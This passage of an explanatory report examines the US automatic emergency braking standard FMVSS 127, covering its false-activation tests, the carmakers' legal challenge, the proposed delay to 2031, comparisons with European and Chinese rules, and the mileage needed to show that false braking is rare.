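NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 in May 2024. It applies to cars, vans and pickups weighing up to 10,000 pounds when loaded, and it has four main requirements, which NHTSA (2024) summarised that November in a reply to carmakers' petitions:

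- The car must warn the driver and brake for an imminent collision with a vehicle ahead at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h. For pedestrians, the upper limit is 73 km/h.
- In track tests at up to 100 km/h (62 mph), it must not touch the vehicle or mannequin in front of it.
- It must pass two false-activation tests.
- It must detect its own malfunctions, including a blocked sensor, and tell the driver.

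AEB has to avoid the collision on its own only at speeds up to 50 mph (80 km/h). In faster tests, including those at 62 mph, the tester also applies the brakes to represent a driver who reacts but brakes too weakly.

The pedestrian tests take place in daylight and in darkness. NHTSA included darkness because 77 percent of pedestrian deaths happen then.

In the first false-activation test, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate of the kind that road crews lay across a trench. In the second, it drives between two parked cars at the same speed. The regulation requires AEB to add less than 0.25 g, or about 2.5 metres per second squared (m/s²), to the deceleration that the driver's own braking would produce.

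A car can therefore brake for the steel plate and still pass. Braking just below the limit for two seconds would slow it from 80 to about 62 km/h. Many of the slowdowns that Tesla drivers reported were about this strong. Losing 10 mph in two seconds is a deceleration of 2.2 m/s², which would pass the test. However, those complaints concerned cruise control, and the standard covers only AEB.

### What two staged scenes can show

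Both scenes are based on errors that have occurred on real roads. The steel plate tests whether a car brakes for a strong radar echo from the ground, as the recalled Toyota and Lexus cars did. The parked cars test whether the software treats objects beside the lane as if they were in the car's path.

Neither test includes an overpass, a shadow or a curve. A car whose radar can't measure height could pass both and still brake for overpasses. Truck drivers have told regulators about false activations caused by guardrails on curves, according to Land Line, but a test on a straight track would not reproduce those activations.

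To fill some of these gaps, a test track could include a mock overpass or a curved guardrail. Shadows are harder to include because their position and darkness change with the sun, and US law requires safety standards to be objective. A tester could use a printed dark patch instead, but a system might respond to it differently than to a real shadow.

The number of test runs also matters. If a car drives over the plate ten times without braking, it could still brake falsely on as many as 26 percent of passes, at 95 percent confidence. A test on one vehicle is also unlikely to find a fault that affects only a few vehicles. Paccar estimated in its recall that one truck in 1,000 had the faulty radar setting, so a randomly chosen truck would almost certainly have passed.

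The tests are still useful for finding gross design errors. Every collision test rewards more sensitive AEB, and only the false-activation tests penalise a system for being too sensitive. But they cover only two scenes, which every designer knows in advance.

NHTSA considered replacing the staged tests by having manufacturers document how they dealt with false activations during development, or by having cars store data about each activation. The final rule kept the tests.

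### Would the speed requirement make braking erratic?

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), which represents most large carmakers, challenged the standard in a federal appeals court on 17 January 2025. It considers it unrealistic to require cars to avoid collisions at up to 62 mph. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, reports that the Alliance's president, John Bozzella, has said cars with AEB would drive unpredictably and erratically without substantial changes.

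The physics partly supports this argument. As calculated earlier, a driver at 80 km/h can still steer around an obstacle for more than half a second after the last moment to brake, so AEB can't wait for the driver to steer and still pass the test. If a driver changes lanes late, the car could therefore brake just before they turn the wheel. At 100 km/h, full braking has to begin about 1.8 seconds before the collision, but in those tests the tester is already pressing the brake pedal, which shows that the driver wants to slow down.

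Braking early for a real vehicle is annoying, but it isn't a false activation. The requirement would cause more false activations only if designers also accepted weaker evidence that an obstacle exists. That is plausible, because the car has to decide from further away. To stop from 40 km/h, it must start braking about 10 metres from a stalled car, which is then about 300 pixels wide in the image from the camera described earlier. To stop from 100 km/h, it must start at about 50 metres, where the stalled car is only 60 pixels wide. But if the camera first detects the stalled car at 100 metres, the moving car has 1.8 seconds, or 54 frames, to confirm the detection before it must brake. Better sensors can also provide stronger evidence at the same distance.

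In its 2024 reply to the carmakers' petitions, NHTSA argued that the standard requires a car to avoid contact but does not dictate when or how hard it brakes. The agency also cited its tests of 2023 models, in which one vehicle avoided contact at every speed and in every scenario. That vehicle cost less than the market average, and its maker had not designed it to meet the standard. In an IIHS test in which vehicles approached a stationary vehicle at 70 km/h, 10 percent of 2023 models avoided contact in every run, compared with 56 percent of 2024 models.

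The Alliance had pointed out in its petition that the best vehicle NHTSA tested did not avoid contact in every run under the most demanding condition, and that IIHS had not tested above 70 km/h. That limit is significant because stopping from 100 km/h takes about twice the distance of stopping from 70. The results show rapid progress at moderate speeds but not that a whole fleet could pass at the highest speeds.

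The carmakers also asked for two changes to the scoring, and NHTSA refused both. One would have permitted contact at up to 10 km/h. At high speed, this would barely change when a car has to brake. A car braking from 80 km/h at 9 m/s² needs only 0.43 metres less to slow to 10 km/h than to stop, so it could brake 0.02 seconds later. The Alliance cited NHTSA research in which the moment of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds. A car at 80 km/h that brakes 0.15 seconds too late hits the target at 28 km/h.

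The other request, to let a vehicle pass if it succeeds in, for example, five of seven runs, would make more difference. Suppose a car avoids the target in 95 percent of runs and faces 20 test conditions. It has a 36 percent chance of passing them all with one run per condition, and a 93 percent chance if it needs at least five successes in seven runs. To have a 95 percent chance of passing with one run per condition, a car can fail only about once in 390 runs. A maker could gain that margin by having the car brake earlier, which carmakers say drivers will dislike, or by making detection and braking more consistent, which would also help drivers on real roads.

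NHTSA also refused to let carmakers install a control whose sole purpose is to switch AEB off. This rule keeps drivers from giving up AEB's protection after one annoying activation. It also makes false activations more of a burden, since an owner whose car brakes at the same bridge every morning can't simply switch the system off.

The dispute lacks data comparing false activations in cars tuned to pass these tests with those in similar cars tuned to today's lower requirements. The carmakers' prediction is a reasonable engineering concern, but without that comparison the size of the effect is unknown.

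### The proposed delay to 2031

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large carmakers to comply with its automatic emergency braking rule from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers would have until 2032. The agency's headline, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, caused some confusion because the text describes a proposed rule with 60 days for public comment.

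The 2029 deadline remains in force unless NHTSA adopts the proposed extension to 2031. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) correctly described the agency as seeking an extension, but several reports treated the extension as final. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* said NHTSA "has extended" the deadline, and Land Line wrote that carmakers "now have until" 2031. The carmakers' lawsuit has been on hold since February 2025, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

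NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The agency cited preliminary tests of 2025 models, in which cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Its announcement gives no figures, so readers can't compare these results with the 56 percent that NHTSA cited in 2024. Both findings could be true, since the earlier one covered a single scenario at 70 km/h.

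Commercial vehicles are further behind. IIHS (2026) found in October that marginal and poor ratings were common among cargo vans and heavy-duty pickups in its crash-avoidance tests. But at least one vehicle earned a good rating in each test, which suggests the others could improve.

Opponents of the delay argue that the industry has had enough time. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) notes that 90 percent of new cars already have some form of AEB. That is weak evidence that they can meet the federal standard, because the voluntary commitment that put AEB in most new cars required far less. A system qualified if it reduced speed by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. Many current systems do much better than that, according to IIHS.

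The group's concern about the harm from delay is more convincing. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year. If each model year of compliant cars saves that many lives over its time on the road, a two-year delay could lead to up to about 720 more deaths. The real number would be lower, because many cars will meet some or all of the requirements before the deadline.

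The proposal would also clarify the permitted variation in test speeds and add a procedure for checking that cars detect malfunctions. More importantly for false activations, NHTSA asked for data on how often they occur and how dangerous unexpected braking is. Carmakers are best placed to provide this because they can collect records from their customers' cars. But they also have an interest in a weaker standard, so the agency would need the underlying data as well as the totals.

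Safety ratings could push carmakers to improve AEB before the standard applies, but the US ratings update is also behind schedule. The Spokesman-Review's *NHTSA delays new car rating updates for one year at industry* reported in September 2025 that NHTSA had postponed tougher AEB criteria from the 2026 to the 2027 model year.

### The stalled rule for heavy trucks

The 2023 proposal to require AEB on heavy trucks has made little progress. NHTSA and the federal truck-safety agency estimated that the requirement could prevent more than 19,000 crashes and save 155 lives a year. The comment period ended in September 2023. In July 2026, the government's regulatory agenda listed a revised proposal for publication that month, according to Safety+Health's *New requirements for automatic braking and electronic logging are on DOT’s*. In September, the revised proposal was still expected "any day now",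 according to Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates*.

Land Line, the magazine of the truck drivers' association OOIDA, welcomes the delay, mainly because of false activations like those in the Daimler investigation. It describes a driver whose truck jackknifed on a snowy Michigan highway after the brakes came on for no reason. On a slippery road, even moderate braking can make a trailer swing round, so a deceleration limit that is safe for a car on dry tarmac may be too high for a truck on snow. A truck standard would need its own false-activation tests, ideally with different loads.

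Trucks already have AEB from several suppliers, so postponing the rule also leaves the systems that drivers complain about on the road without a federal minimum standard. The EU has required AEB on most new heavy trucks since 2015.

### Rules in Europe and China

UN Regulation 152, which the EU and Japan apply to cars and vans, covers false activations more extensively than the US standard does. Manufacturers must design AEB to avoid braking when there is no risk of an imminent collision, and demonstrate this to the authority that approves the vehicle. The demonstration must cover a list of scenes, including turns at junctions, a vehicle ahead turning off, a bend with a guardrail and a stationary object, and a lane shift at roadworks. The two US tests leave out some of these situations.

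The regulation sets no maximum rate of false activations per mile. How well it limits them depends partly on how closely the authority examines the manufacturer's evidence. In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can later buy one and test it. A US standard therefore needs tests that an outsider can repeat, whereas a European authority can ask for documents and simulations before the car goes on sale.

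Regulation 152 also sets a lower standard for braking. Its original version required cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle only at speeds up to about 40 km/h, and the regulation allows failures in up to a tenth of the car-to-car test runs. At that speed, AEB can delay braking to give the driver a chance to steer, so the European approach largely avoids the conflict that US carmakers complain about, but it requires less protection at higher speeds.

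Euro NCAP's ratings encourage carmakers to do better than the law requires. A car earns points for avoiding collisions in many scenarios, and AEB qualifies only if it switches itself on at the start of each journey. A system that brakes too readily could still score well. Euro NCAP's 2026 protocols give more weight to how driver-assistance systems behave on real roads, which may expose some nuisance braking, but false activations are too rare for a short drive to measure how often they happen.

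China will require AEB on new passenger cars and light commercial vehicles from January 2028, under the standard GB 39901-2025. Chinese AEB standards have used staged false-activation tests, with vehicles in neighbouring lanes and an iron plate on the road. Like the similar American tests, these check how a car responds to known scenes, so they can't show how often it brakes falsely in ordinary driving.

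### Harm from a system that works as designed

Traditional safety engineering deals with faults. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning components or programs. The lost radar setting in the Paccar trucks and the broken communication between Tesla's chips were malfunctions of this kind, because the systems did not work as their designers intended.

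A car whose radar can't measure height may brake for a bridge even when every part works as specified, because the specification is inadequate for that road. ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses this kind of hazard under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It applies to both false activations and missed detections.

Under this standard, engineers look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that turn a system's limitation into dangerous behaviour. The radar's limitation is that it cannot measure height, and a bridge just beyond a crest could be the triggering condition. Engineers assess how serious the resulting braking would be, change the system if the risk is unacceptable, and test it again. They could add a radar that measures height, require the camera to confirm the obstacle, or limit the braking force.

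The standard divides driving scenarios into four groups by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers can test known hazardous scenarios directly, but they have to search for unknown hazardous ones through long road trials, varied simulations and reports from cars already in use. Each one they find moves to the known group, where they can work on it.

The ISO 21448 process suits false activations better than two staged tests do, because it covers shadows, bends and other causes of false braking on the road. But the standard sets no numerical limit for acceptable risk. Each manufacturer chooses and justifies its own target, so two companies could follow the same process and accept very different rates of false braking. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A regulator who relied on it would have to judge a company's reasoning, which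 is harder than checking whether a car hit a mannequin.

### How many miles would show that false activations are rare?

Suppose a regulator required fewer than one false activation per 100,000 miles. At that limit, a family car driving 12,000 miles a year would brake falsely about once every eight years. If false activations occur independently at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none in a test is:

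probability of no false activations = e^(−rate × miles)

To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below the limit, the tester needs enough miles for a car exactly at the limit to have only a 5 percent chance of getting through without an event:

miles = ln(20) / rate = 3.0 × 100,000 = about 300,000

Driving 300,000 miles at an average of 40 mph takes 7,500 hours. One car driven day and night would need about ten months, and ten cars would need about one month.

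A car that meets the requirement can still fail this test. If its true rate is one false activation per 200,000 miles, half the limit, it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 300,000 miles without one. For a 90 percent chance, its rate would have to be about one per 2.8 million miles. A longer test that allows a few false activations is more likely to pass such a car and gives the same confidence.

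| False activations allowed | Miles needed for 95% confidence | Chance that a car at half the limit passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 474,000 | 31% |
| 2 | 630,000 | 39% |
| 5 | 1,050,000 | 57% |

The result applies only to the kind of driving tested. Three hundred thousand miles in sunny Arizona provide little evidence of how a car will respond to low winter sun in Michigan, and testers won't find a problem at the overpass near Louisville if the car never passes it. A software update that changes detection or braking also weakens the evidence, because the tested version is no longer the one on the road.

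Driving these distances would be expensive for a regulator with a few test cars, but a carmaker's customers cover them quickly: 1,000 cars drive 300,000 miles in about nine days. A new version of AEB could run in the background on those cars and record when it would have braked, without applying the brakes, much as Tesla planned to do with its radar in 2016. Engineers would then review the sensor data from each event to determine whether braking was necessary. The same recordings could show how close the vehicle behind was, and so how many of the false activations would have put it at risk.
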